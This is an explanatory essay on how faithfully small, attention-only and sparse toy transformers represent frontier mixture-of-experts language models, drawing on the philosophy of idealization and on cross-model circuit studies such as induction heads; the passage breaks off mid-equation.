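# How faithfully small and sparse toy models represent frontier language models

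## What do small and sparse models leave out of a frontier model?

A toy model is a deliberately simplified neural network that researchers study to learn about a larger one. Toy models are common in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out, part by part, how a trained network produces its output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) compare this task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Researchers most want to understand frontier models, the most capable large language models of their time, but these are too large for anyone to analyze completely. They therefore often study something smaller: a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with one or two layers, a transformer with most of its connections missing, or a small network that doesn't handle language at all.

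A toy model's target is the larger model, or class of models, that the researcher wants to learn about, and a departure is any difference between the toy and its target. Size is the most visible departure. The largest open models of 2026 also pass information between layers differently from the usual toys, use different attention mechanisms, and go through stages of training that the toys don't.

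### Tokens, layers and circuits

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tokenizer that has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and splits the number 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a series of layers. It then converts the vector at each position into a probability for every possible next token.

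Interpretability researchers call the path of that vector through the layers the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it, and adds the result back, so that x′ = x + F(x), where x is the stream before the layer, x′ is the stream after it, and F is the layer's computation. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, but it carries each layer's output to later layers.

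A standard transformer has two types of layer. Attention layers move information between positions, and each consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream at every position. It scores the query at the current position against the keys at the current and earlier positions, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. It then multiplies the average by another matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Where a head reads from and what it copies depend on different weights, so researchers can study them separately.

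The multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called the feed-forward layer, works on one position at a time. Its units, called neurons, each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, apply a nonlinear function to the sum and write the result back.

Researchers look for features and circuits inside a model. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes an input. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a behaviour.

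Researchers can read circuits directly from the weights of a very small model. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the output is a sum with one term for each route from input to output. The direct route bypasses the attention heads and can only predict the next token from the present one. It helps to capture, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Each head adds a route through which an earlier token A and the present token B together raise or lower the probability of a next token C. This let Elhage and colleagues convert the weights of such a model into tables of three-token patterns.

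The same expansion gives (1 + H)^L routes for a model with L attention layers of H heads each. A model with two layers of eight heads has 81 routes. A model with 61 layers of 128 heads, the dimensions of the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, would have more than 10^128. This count ignores the MLPs, whose nonlinear functions cannot be expanded so simply.

Crowding in the residual stream is a further obstacle. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, there are therefore about 100 neurons per residual stream dimension in the earlier layers and another 100 in the later ones. All of these neurons share the residual stream. The researchers expect its activations to be unusually hard to interpret at such points.

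The simplest toy models leave out the MLPs, which are the hardest part to interpret. Elhage and colleagues removed them partly because attention heads were a new problem worth isolating, and partly because they had had much less success understanding MLPs. They call the removal a "very substantive change" and a major weakness of their work.

### Five kinds of stand-in

Researchers study five kinds of systems in place of large models. These differ in how closely they resemble a language model and in how much the researcher knows in advance about what there is to find.

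Toy models trained on synthetic features are the furthest from language. In a typical set-up, which has no tokens or attention, each input is a list of numbers, most of them zero, and the network has to compress the list into a layer with fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. Because the researcher invented the features, they know exactly what the features are and can easily see which direction the network has assigned to each.

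Small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks have the same type of architecture as frontier models, but their tasks are artificial. A common one is addition modulo a fixed number, where the sum starts again from zero once it reaches that number, like the hours on a clock. Modulo 113, there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 problems, so a researcher can check the network on every possible input, which nobody can do for a model that takes text.

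Small language models predict the next token of real or simplified text, such as stories limited to a young child's vocabulary. A large model does the same task in its main phase of training, but small models have less capacity. The attention-only transformers of Elhage and colleagues, which have at most two layers, also lack MLPs.

Transformers can also be trained to be sparse. OpenAI's weight-sparse language models, for example, were trained with most of their weights held at exactly zero, which makes the few remaining connections easier to trace.

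The last kind of toy model is not trained. A person writes a short program, such as one that reverses a list, and a compiler translates it into the weights of a transformer. The mechanism is known before anyone inspects the model, so compiled transformers are useful for testing interpretability methods. However, they cannot show what training would have produced, because a programmer chose the mechanism.

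### Four meanings of "sparse"

"Sparse" has four meanings in this literature, and a toy model may be sparse in a different sense from the model it represents.

Feature sparsity is a property of the data. Most texts do not mention chess, so a feature for chess is absent from nearly all inputs. Researchers set this rarity themselves when they use synthetic features, whereas the text determines it for a language model.

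In a weight-sparse network, most weights are exactly zero, so most pairs of components are not connected, whatever the input. If a neuron takes input from only 10 of 512 dimensions, a person can draw a diagram of its connections.

With activation sparsity, only a few neurons are active on any one input, though the weights may all be non-zero. The set of active neurons changes with the input.

Expert sparsity is a feature of mixture-of-experts models, the dominant design among the largest open models. Raschka explains in a survey of such models that a block (an attention layer and its MLP) has many parallel MLPs, called "experts", in place of a single one, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. In DeepSeek-V3, a model from December 2024, each such layer has 256 routed experts. The router selects eight of them for each token, and one additional expert runs on every token,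 so the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token.

It is tempting to read these figures as weight sparsity, because more than nine tenths of the network takes no part in any one prediction. The equations in Trinity Large, the model of Sirovatka and colleagues, show why that is wrong. The layer computes

output = u + Σ Sᵢ(u) + Σ gᵢ · Eᵢ(u)

where u is the input, the Sᵢ are experts that always run, the Eᵢ are the routed experts and gᵢ is the gate of expert i. The gate is zero unless the router ranks the expert among the top few for this token. So the zero is in the gate, a number that the router computes afresh each time, while the expert's own weights remain in place for the next token that needs them. The developers also take care that no expert falls idle for good. During training they raise a bias in favour of experts that receive too few tokens and lower it for those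 that receive too many.

A selected expert is as densely connected as an ordinary MLP. Each expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 3,072 neurons, each connected to all 7,168 input dimensions, and its three matrices contain 3 × 7,168 × 3,072, or about 66 million, weights. Expert sparsity is closer to a coarse form of activation sparsity, because only 7 of the 385 experts in each layer run on a given token and the neurons in the other 378 contribute nothing. A researcher who traces a circuit through such a layer has to deal with dense connections and also find out which experts the router chose.

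### A toy transformer beside a frontier-scale one

The designs of the leading closed models are largely undisclosed, so any comparison between their architecture and a toy model's is guesswork. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as a system that runs the user's text through a hidden procedure, which may include several language models and extra processing steps. For an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, the tokenizer and a full description of the architecture.

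DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, is better documented, and the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives a value for every property in the table below. The model is better described as frontier-scale than as frontier, because its developers estimate from standard reasoning benchmarks that it trails the best closed models by three to six months. There are also larger and newer open models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that weights have been released for two more, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4.

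Toy transformers vary too much for a true average, so the table uses a worked example with two attention layers and no MLPs, as in Elhage and colleagues' work. It has a residual stream of 512 dimensions and eight heads of 64 dimensions. Each layer has four 512 × 512 matrices, or about a million weights. The rows on position encoding, context length and training data give common choices.

| Property | Toy transformer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
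|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | About 2 million, plus the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back | 1.6 trillion |
| Parameters active per token | All attention weights | 49 billion (about 3%) |
| Layers | 2, attention only | 61, each with attention and experts |
| Residual stream | 512 dimensions | Four parallel streams of 7,168 dimensions |
| Attention | 8 heads per layer; every earlier token available | 128 query heads per layer; two forms of compressed attention, mostly in alternation |
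| Position encoding | Absolute: one vector for each position | Rotary, on 64 of each head's 512 dimensions |
| Normalisation | LayerNorm, or none | RMSNorm, also on queries and key-value entries |
| Expert routing | None | 1 shared and 384 routed experts per layer; 6 routed experts active per token |
| Context length | A few tokens to a few thousand | 1 million tokens |
| Training data | No standard amount; 12,769 distinct problems for addition modulo 113 | 33 trillion tokens |
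| Post-training | None | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of specialist models, then distillation into one model |

The argument for using toy models is that they share the basic structure of frontier models. Raschka notes that the open models of 2024 and 2025 are still structurally similar to GPT-2, from 2019. Position encoding, attention and the activation function have changed, but the models still stack blocks of attention and feed-forward layers. A two-layer transformer has the same structure, except for any parts its designer removed.

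The parts a designer leaves out of a toy model can make up most of a frontier model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 385 experts in each of its 61 layers, and each expert has 66 million weights. Together, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, and an attention-only toy has no counterpart to them. The experts also contain about 72 million neurons, or 1.2 million per layer, which is 165 times the width of the vector that each layer reads. That ratio was four in the ordinary MLPs that Elhage and colleagues had in mind.

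The residual stream itself has changed in the newest designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro carries four streams side by side and updates them by the rule

X′ = BX + C · F(AX)

where A blends the four streams into the one vector that the layer reads, C distributes the layer's output over the four, and B mixes the streams with one another. The model computes all three partly from the current input. The entries of B are never negative, and its rows and columns each sum to one, so the mixing cannot amplify the signal as it passes through many layers. In the ordinary transformer of Elhage and colleagues, what a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer removes it, and a fixed product of matrices describes how strongly any layer reads from any earlier one. Under the new rule that product acquires a multiplier which varies from token to token, because A, B and C do. The directions survive, since the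 mixing acts across the streams and leaves the 7,168 dimensions alone.

Kimi K3 changes the residual stream differently. According to the announcement by Kimi (2026), its "Attention Residuals" retrieve the results of earlier layers selectively, whereas the ordinary stream adds them all up uniformly. Two of the largest documented models of the year therefore do not use the plain sum found in most toy transformers.

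Attention also differs. A head in a toy transformer copies from individual tokens. A head in DeepSeek-V4-Pro can do this for the latest 128 tokens, but over longer distances it copies from entries that each merge several tokens. In roughly half of the layers, each entry merges the keys and values of four tokens, and each query uses only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries. This is called "sparse attention", where "sparse" refers to the limited positions a head can read, not to zero weights. The remaining layers merge 128 tokens into each entry and keep all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens.

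Frontier models have no standard arrangement of attention layers that a toy model could copy. Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* model card lists 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of another attention type. Trinity Large alternates three layers that attend only to a local window with one that attends to the whole text.

Position encoding follows the same pattern. Attention doesn't account for word order unless the designer adds position information. The older method adds a vector for each absolute position. Rotary encoding instead rotates parts of the queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so the score between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Trinity Large uses rotary encoding in its local layers and no position encoding in its global ones.

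Of their simplifications, Elhage and colleagues worry least about leaving normalisation out of their equations. Normalisation rescales a vector so that its numbers stay within a workable range, and they argue that the neighbouring weights can absorb it, except for a scale that varies with the input. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses a simplified version of the older LayerNorm called RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries.

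The last rows of the table concern training, where toy and frontier models differ most. At three tokens per problem, all of addition modulo 113 amounts to 38,307 tokens, while a single training step of DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses up to 94.4 million. The developers lengthened the training sequences in stages from about 4,000 tokens to a million and introduced sparse attention partway through. *DeepSeek-V4* reports repeated spikes in the training loss, which the developers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. They capped the numbers inside the experts and, whenever a spike occurred, temporarily used a slightly older copy of the weights to choose experts. Both measures worked, but the developers say they do not fully understand why.

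A toy language model trained only to predict text lacks the second phase of training that DeepSeek-V4-Pro went through. After that model learned to predict text, its developers trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics, coding, work as a software agent and following instructions. Each specialist learned first from good examples in its field (supervised fine-tuning) and then from rewards for successful answers (reinforcement learning). The developers then combined the specialists through on-policy distillation. They had a single model write its own answers and adjusted it until its next-token probabilities came close to those of the specialists. This second phase contributes much to behaviour such as following instructions or working through a problem at length.

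## When is a difference only an omission, and when does it lead to a false equivalence?

The two-layer transformer in the table above differs from DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every row, but a conclusion drawn from it may depend on only one or two of those differences, or on none. Other sciences face the same problem. Physicists reason about frictionless planes and biologists about infinite populations, and philosophers of science have developed terms for how such models differ from real systems.

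### Abstraction and idealization

The two main terms are abstraction and idealization. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, defines an abstract description as one that leaves a lot out but isn't meant to be literally false. An idealized description treats its object as having features it clearly lacks, for simplicity. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, quotes Martin Jones, who calls abstraction "a matter of complete silence" about the features a model leaves out. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) defines idealization as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories, so getting the number of layers in a network wrong by accident doesn't count as idealization.

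A model can be both abstract and idealized. Godfrey-Smith's example is a basic model of natural selection that tracks how common each variant of a single gene is. Describing a population only by these frequencies is an abstraction. The model also idealizes the population by treating it as infinitely large and free of mutation, when no real population is infinite and mutation almost always occurs. A description can't be both abstract and idealized about the same feature, since it either leaves the feature out or misstates it.

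A toy model can omit a property of its target or distort it. If the toy has no counterpart to the property, that is an omission, and the toy gives no information about the property. For example, an attention-only transformer omits the experts of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A distortion occurs when the toy has the property in a different form or amount. A toy with absolute position encoding distorts the position encoding of a target that uses rotary encoding, and a toy with a context of a thousand tokens distorts the context length of a target with a million.

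The line is less clear than these examples suggest, because it is hard to leave something out of a working model without replacing it with something false. Godfrey-Smith notes that a physicist who wants an equation that ignores friction usually has to imagine that friction is absent. Toy transformers have a stronger form of this problem. An essay about attention can simply not mention MLPs, but a network trained without MLPs has to predict text without them, and training adjusts its attention heads accordingly. Removing the MLPs may therefore distort the heads as well. Sánchez-Dorado cites a parallel from biology, where a model of development that leaves out the environment distorts the contribution of the genes.

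A toy model may omit or distort features of its target, but a false equivalence is an error in reasoning by the person using the model, who infers that the target shares a property or mechanism of the model without evidence that the two correspond in that respect. Nicholaos Jones, in *Don't Blame the Idealizations*, argues that scientists and philosophers too often blame idealizing conditions when a hypothesis misrepresents the world. In his view, these conditions help to fix the content of the hypothesis and so do not make it false. For instance, the statement "in a transformer without MLPs, the effects of two heads add up" can be true. A researcher makes an error by dropping the condition about MLPs and applying the rest of the statement to a frontier model.

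Even very similar models can lead to a false equivalence. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) compared copies of one small language model that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. Heads of the same kind formed in layer 3 of some copies and in layer 4 of others, so anyone who generalized the layer number from one copy to another would often have been wrong.

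Godfrey-Smith describes how people can simplify a description by leaving something out, find that the description works well, and wrongly conclude that what they left out doesn't exist. Similarly, a researcher who explains much of a small model's behaviour through its attention heads could come to believe that attention heads explain most of what a large model does.

### Testing a claim against a departure

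Whether a difference between a toy model and its target matters depends on the claim. To check, a researcher can state the claim, including which target it is about, then pick one property that differs and ask whether the claim would still hold if the toy model had the target's version of that property. If it would, the difference is only an omission for this claim. If it wouldn't, extending the claim to the target is a false equivalence. If nobody can tell, the claim remains one about the toy model.

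Rice (2019), in *Models Don’t Decompose That Way*, quotes a similar criterion from the philosophers Mehmet Elgin and Elliott Sober, who call an idealization harmless if correcting it "wouldn't make much difference in the predicted value of the effect variable". They had in mind models in evolutionary biology that describe natural selection correctly but ignore chance. An interpretability researcher usually wants to know how a network produces its output as well as what the output is, so a departure is harmless only if it barely changes the prediction and leaves the mechanism the same.

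For example, an attention-only transformer has no MLPs, but this omission doesn't affect the claim that only attention heads move information from one position in the text to another. The claim is true of the toy model, which has no other component that could do it. It remains true when MLPs are restored, because they work on one position at a time and so give the fifth token no new way to influence the vector at the ninth. The same is true if experts replace the MLPs. This follows from the definitions of the components, so no experiment is necessary.

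A second claim about the same toy model fails the test. In a transformer with one attention layer and no MLPs, the total effect of two heads on the scores for the next token is the sum of their separate effects, if one sets normalisation aside. Now restore an MLP after the attention layer. Suppose the first head writes a = 1 if there is an open bracket earlier in the text, the second writes b = 1 if there is a question word, and both write 0 otherwise. A neuron in the MLP could compute

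max(0, a + b − 1)

and use the result to make a question mark more likely. With only one of the two signals present, the neuron gives max(0, 1 − 1) = 0. With both it gives max(0, 2 − 1) = 1. Each head has no effect through this neuron on its own, but together they have one. A researcher who carried the addition rule over from the toy model, and studied the heads one at a time, would miss what the neuron does.

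The effect of an omission also depends on whether a claim is about what a model can do, can't do or does. A transformer with MLPs can compute anything that a transformer with the same attention layers and no MLPs can, because the MLP weights could all be zero. Claims about what an attention-only model can do therefore still hold when MLPs are added, but claims about what it can't do often don't, as the neuron above shows. Neither kind of claim tells us what a model will learn in training. A model with MLPs could match brackets with its attention heads alone, as an attention-only model has to, but it could also learn another method.

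### Objections from the philosophy of science

Sánchez-Dorado doubts that anyone can separate harmless omissions from harmful distortions in general, because the answer depends on the model's purpose and on what scientists consider important. Her example is Marie Tharp, who mapped the floor of the Atlantic in the 1950s. Tharp omitted the water, but then had to invent the shadows the mountains would cast if sunlight reached them. She and her colleague Bruce Heezen also drew heights at forty times the horizontal scale, because at true scale the mid-ocean mountain range would have shrunk almost to a line.

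Tharp's maps showed a V-shaped valley along the crest of that range, which helped persuade geologists that the continents move. Correcting the map's scale would not remove the valley, so the claim that it exists passes the test. A claim about how steep its sides are, read directly off the map, would fail. As Sánchez-Dorado argues, the same distortion is harmless for one purpose and misleading for another. This rules out a permanent list of harmless departures, but it doesn't count against the test, because we begin the test by specifying the claim.

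Her point about timing is harder to accommodate. Tharp found out which features of the sea floor mattered by drawing them, whereas philosophers often write as though scientists knew from the start which features were irrelevant and then left them out. Interpretability researchers are in much the same position as Tharp, because nobody has a complete enough account of a large language model to judge what a small one can safely omit. A difference that seemed harmless when a researcher designed the toy model may matter for a claim made later.

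Rice argues that many of the best scientific models can't be divided, as defenders of idealized models often assume, into accurate parts that account for the model's success and inaccurate parts that distort only what is irrelevant. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Its derivation assumes that the molecules take up no space, exert no forces on each other, and have statistically independent velocities. No real gas meets all of these conditions. But physicists rely on them to apply the statistics from which the law follows, so it makes little sense to ask what the law would look like without them.

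The expansion of an attention-only transformer into separate routes is partly like this. Elhage and colleagues could write the whole output as a sum over routes because the model had no MLPs. If MLPs were added back, the terms for routes that bypass them would still exist, but the rest of the output wouldn't split up in the same way. Heads in the second layer would also read what the first layer's MLP had written, which could change where they attend. Correcting the inaccurate part of the analysis would therefore also change the accurate part.

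Rice also points out that idealizations often distort features that do make a difference. The Hardy–Weinberg model in genetics predicts that two variants of a gene with frequencies p and q give the three possible pairings in the proportions p², 2pq and q². It leaves out chance, which affects every finite population. The MLPs of a language model clearly matter too, since the experts hold nearly all of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's parameters, so nobody can defend an attention-only toy model by arguing that it omits only unimportant parts.

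Rice's own defence of idealized models rests on universality, the physics term for very different systems showing the same large-scale behaviour. Many animal species, for example, reach an equal ratio of males to females despite differences in population size and inheritance. If a model and its target belong to the same class of such systems, scientists can use the model to learn how one quantity depends on another, even if quite different mechanisms produce that dependence in the two systems. This could justify conclusions about how a language model's accuracy changes with the amount of training data. It gives much less support to claims about circuits, because there the mechanism is what interpretability researchers want to learn about.

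The test also involves asking what would happen if someone restored the missing property. In *Deidealization*, Knuuttila and Morgan (2019) argue that scientists can seldom do this by simply reversing their steps. In one of their examples from economics, Frank Knight imagined a person with perfect knowledge and foresight. Knight later said his assumptions implied a person with no intelligence at all, a slot machine. To make this person realistic, an economist would have to add the ability to reason as well as remove the perfection. It is similarly difficult to give a toy model the post-training that DeepSeek-V4-Pro received. A transformer with 2 million parameters would probably almost never solve a hard problem correctly, so reinforcement learning would have nothing to reward. A researcher would first have to build a much larger model.

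Knuuttila and Morgan distinguish between factors that a model treats as absent, those it treats as too small to matter, and those it holds constant. Each is difficult to put back. Absent factors may interact with the ones already in the model, and small factors may add up. An interpretability researcher who wants to add MLPs to a trained attention-only network has no particular set of MLP weights to put back, so they have to train a new network, and its attention heads may turn out differently. A single normalisation step may be safe to ignore, but a deep network applies many.

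According to Knuuttila and Morgan, scientists often start with a simple, abstract model instead of simplifying a complicated one. This describes toy models trained on synthetic features well, since nobody made them by removing parts from a language model and there is no fuller version to return to. Knuuttila and Morgan also conclude that there is no precise way to say how idealized a model is overall. Fidelity, meaning how closely a toy model agrees with its target, therefore only makes sense for a named property.

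Researchers often can't restore the missing part as the test describes, so the test is best understood as requiring them to explain why a given difference wouldn't overturn a claim they extend from a toy model to a larger one. Sometimes the definitions of the components provide the reason, as they did for the movement of information between positions. Where they don't, researchers can train models with and without the missing part, or look for the claimed mechanism in the larger model. Keeping a written record of the differences lets them see which ones they still haven't explained.

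Knuuttila and Morgan cite the philosopher Lawrence Sklar, who calls an idealization controllable if scientists can use a theory to work out how far their conclusions will diverge from the real system's behaviour. Physicists often have such a theory. Interpretability researchers mostly don't, at least for the effects of training, so they have to rely more on experiments.

### What counts as the same mechanism?

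A researcher looking for a toy model's mechanism in a larger model needs to know what would count as finding it. They may describe a circuit as a list of components, such as the first head in layer 3 and the second head in layer 4. But the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the same circuit in another network to have heads with the same numbers.

Trott compares this to how neuroscientists classify cells. No two brains are wired identically, so neuroscientists group neurons by their function, connections, the genes they express and the timing of their activity. He proposes five "axes of correspondence" for neural networks, along which a finding from one model might carry over to another.

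| Axis | What the circuits in two models share | Example of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do, wherever they are | Both models have heads that attend to the previous token |
| Developmental | The point in training at which they form | These heads form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | Their layer, or their relative depth | These heads are halfway through the layers |
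| Relational | How they interact with other components | These heads come immediately before another type of head |
| Configurational | Their place in the geometry of the weights or activations | The weights of these heads lie in the same region |

Trott thinks two circuits must at least match on the functional axis to implement the same function, and that this is probably the only axis on which they must match. The other axes add detail and can make a match more convincing. Circuits can also match on one axis and differ on another. For example, the second layer of a two-layer toy and the second layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro have the same absolute position but different relative positions, because one is at the end of its network and the other is near the start. Induction heads help a model continue a sequence it has seen before, and Trott considers them a promising candidate because they match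 on several axes.

Trott tested part of this scheme on the Pythia models, a family of open English language models made for research. He used nine seeds at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), or 36 networks in total. Each had trained on about 300 billion tokens, and the developers had saved copies, called checkpoints, during training. Trott examined 16 checkpoints per network, most of them from the first 1,000 training steps. He gave every checkpoint sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each and measured "1-back attention", his term for how strongly each attention head attends to the token immediately before the current one.

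For head h and a sentence of n tokens, the measure is

R = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A(i, i − 1) is the share of its attention that the head gives to token i − 1 when it processes token i. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. If a sentence has four tokens and the shares are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, R is 0.8. Trott averaged R over sentences and tracked the highest value among all the heads in each network.

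In all four sizes of network, strong 1-back attention appeared at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. Trott fitted a single smooth curve to the results from all 36 networks, with the logarithm of the training step as the only predictor. The curve accounted for 95% of the variation (R² = 0.95) without using model size. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for different seeds of the same size and 0.95 for networks of different sizes.

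The heads appeared at predictable times but in much less predictable positions. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 or 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers, and later layers gave less attention to the previous token on average, but Trott describes the overall consistency as relatively low.

In larger models, 1-back attention also began slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak (p < 0.001 for all three). Two networks of different sizes had more similar trajectories if both were large. Trott also measured how far each size lay from the others, relative to the spread among its own seeds. The ratio was 11.4 for the 14-million-parameter models and 3.4, 2.4 and 4.0 for the three larger sizes, in ascending order. The smallest models, the closest of the four to a toy, were therefore the most distinct from the rest.

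These results suggest that a researcher who knew only the smallest Pythia models could have predicted roughly when 1-back attention would appear in one 29 times larger. They would have predicted its strength less accurately and had little basis for naming the layer. By the dependence test, the claim about timing holds when model size changes within this family, but a claim about an exact layer doesn't hold even when only the seed changes.

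But the agreement on timing is probably less striking than the figure of 0.95 makes it seem. Any set of curves that stay low at first and then rise once, at about the same time, will correlate strongly, even if they differ in detail. The networks also had the same basic architecture and training data. Trott chose this narrow comparison deliberately because he reasoned that if findings can't generalize between such similar models, they are unlikely to generalize to less similar ones. His largest model has 410 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro has nearly 4,000 times as many and uses a different form of attention.

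A more basic limitation is that Trott measured attention patterns and not their effects. A head could always attend to the previous token and still copy nothing that helps the prediction. To test this, a researcher would have to ablate the head, which means replacing its output with zero, an average or some other value, and observe what changes. Trott acknowledges this and calls the heads "putative" 1-back heads. Godfrey-Smith warns that people easily start to treat a summary statistic as if it were a distinct part of the machinery, and that warning applies here.

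Trott also answers the objection that interpretability researchers may only want to understand individual models, in which case nothing has to generalize. He thinks the field does aim at general findings, and he quotes earlier work by Olah and colleagues on why this matters. If circuits differed completely between models, researchers would have to focus on a few important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Better automated tools would reduce the need to extrapolate by letting researchers analyze each new model directly, but researchers would still need terms for what the circuits have in common.

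### A formal test for shared mechanisms

Two networks can give the same answers but compute them differently. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way to test whether two networks use the same mechanism. In their terms, an "interpretation" is the high-level algorithm that explains how a model performs a task, and an "implementation" is any network that the algorithm correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations. Their procedure estimates whether two models share an interpretation without anyone having to write it down.

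The procedure first creates variants of each model by altering or disabling components outside the model's circuit for the task. These components don't affect how the model does the task, so every variant should have the same interpretation as the original. The procedure then compares internal representations, using a distance that is small if a linear transformation can turn one network's representations into the other's. It checks whether the representations of a variant of the first model are closer to those of another variant of the same model or to those of the second model. It then repeats the check with the two models swapped.

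If the two models share an interpretation, a variant's own sibling should be closer only about half the time. If they don't, the sibling should nearly always be closer. Sun and Toneva turn this into a score that they call congruity:

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

Here n is the number of rounds, each with two comparisons, and s is the number of comparisons in which the sibling was at least as close. With 100 rounds, s = 100 gives a congruity of 1, s = 150 gives 0.5, and s = 200 gives 0.

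Sun and Toneva first tested congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. Each network receives ten numbers and has to decide whether they are the numbers from 1 to 10 in some order. Sun and Toneva designed six algorithms for this task and hard-coded each as a transformer. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting to detect duplicates. They then generated 100 variants of each transformer, with different architectures and weights but the same algorithm. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so comparing their answers would hardly have distinguished them, but congruity did. It was high between networks with the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms, and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting.

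The next experiment is closer to the use of small models as stand-ins. Sun and Toneva compared language models from two families, GPT-2 and Pythia, with between 85 million and 2.9 billion parameters. The models had to complete a sentence in which John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". Earlier researchers had found that models within each family use a consistent circuit for this task, but the two families' circuits differ. The congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Sun and Toneva conclude that, on this task, interpreting the Pythia model with 160 million parameters is enough to interpret the one with 2.8 billion. Two of the Pythia models also scored unexpectedly high against one GPT-2 model each, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

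Evidence like this could justify drawing conclusions about a large model from a small one that resembles it. Size also may not be the most important difference between models, since on average a Pythia model was a better guide to another Pythia model many times its size than to a GPT-2 model of similar size.

Sun and Toneva also used congruity to test whether GPT-2 predicts the next token in the same way as it identifies parts of speech. This comparison is relevant to toy models that handle something simpler than language. Over all tokens, the congruity was 0.48. It was significantly higher for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, which depend heavily on grammar, but no higher than average for articles and prepositions. A simple task can therefore resemble some of what a language model does but not the rest. The overall score would be hard to interpret without these comparisons,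 because 0.48 doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same or that they are unrelated.

With this procedure, a researcher doesn't have to interpret the large model but still has to know which of its components belong to the circuit, because the variants come from altering the others. Sun and Toneva could rely on circuits that earlier researchers had already found in both families. For a model hundreds of times larger, someone would have to find the circuit first. The answer also depends on how finely one describes the computation. Sun and Toneva tie every interpretation to a chosen level of detail, because they found that a definition of equivalence without one gave absurd results. They also cite evidence that several algorithms can fit one circuit and that several circuits can fit one algorithm. The weights alone therefore don't determine whether two models share a mechanism, so a claim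 that they share one has to specify the task and the level of description.

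## Which circuits found in small models also appear in large ones?

Two circuits from tiny transformers have become standard examples in interpretability. One continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text, and the other adds numbers modulo a fixed number. A claim about such a circuit is a match if a larger model uses the same mechanism for the same job, a partial match if the mechanism is there but its parts or importance differ, and a mismatch if the larger model does the job in another way. Claims about the same circuit can get different grades, as they do for the sequence-continuing circuit.

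### How an induction head completes a sequence

In a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs, Elhage and colleagues found heads that work together to continue repeated text. If a text contains "Ada Byron", with each word a single token, and "Ada" turns up again a page later, these heads make the model more likely to predict "Byron". In general, after A B … A, they make B more likely, whatever tokens A and B are.

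The first head, in layer 1, attends to the previous token at each position and adds a vector to the residual stream that identifies that token. At the position of "Byron", for example, the vector identifies the previous token as "Ada".

The second head, called the induction head, is in layer 2. At the later "Ada", it computes a query from that token and compares it with a key from every earlier position. Each key depends mostly on the label at that position, not on the token itself. The best match is therefore the position right after the first "Ada", which holds "Byron". The head attends to that position and copies the token, which raises the score of "Byron" as the next token.

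Attention turns scores into proportions by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If the matching position scores 5 and nine others score 0, the match receives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) ≈ 148 / 157, or about 94% of the head's attention. When there is no earlier copy of the current token, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and does nothing.

Elhage and colleagues tested this account on random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of English could not help. The induction heads still attended to the right positions.

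A model with one attention layer can't build this circuit, because the keys in its only layer depend on the token at each position and nothing has yet written the label. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into an experiment. They let each head blend every key with the one before it:

k′(j) = s · k(j) + (1 − s) · k(j − 1)

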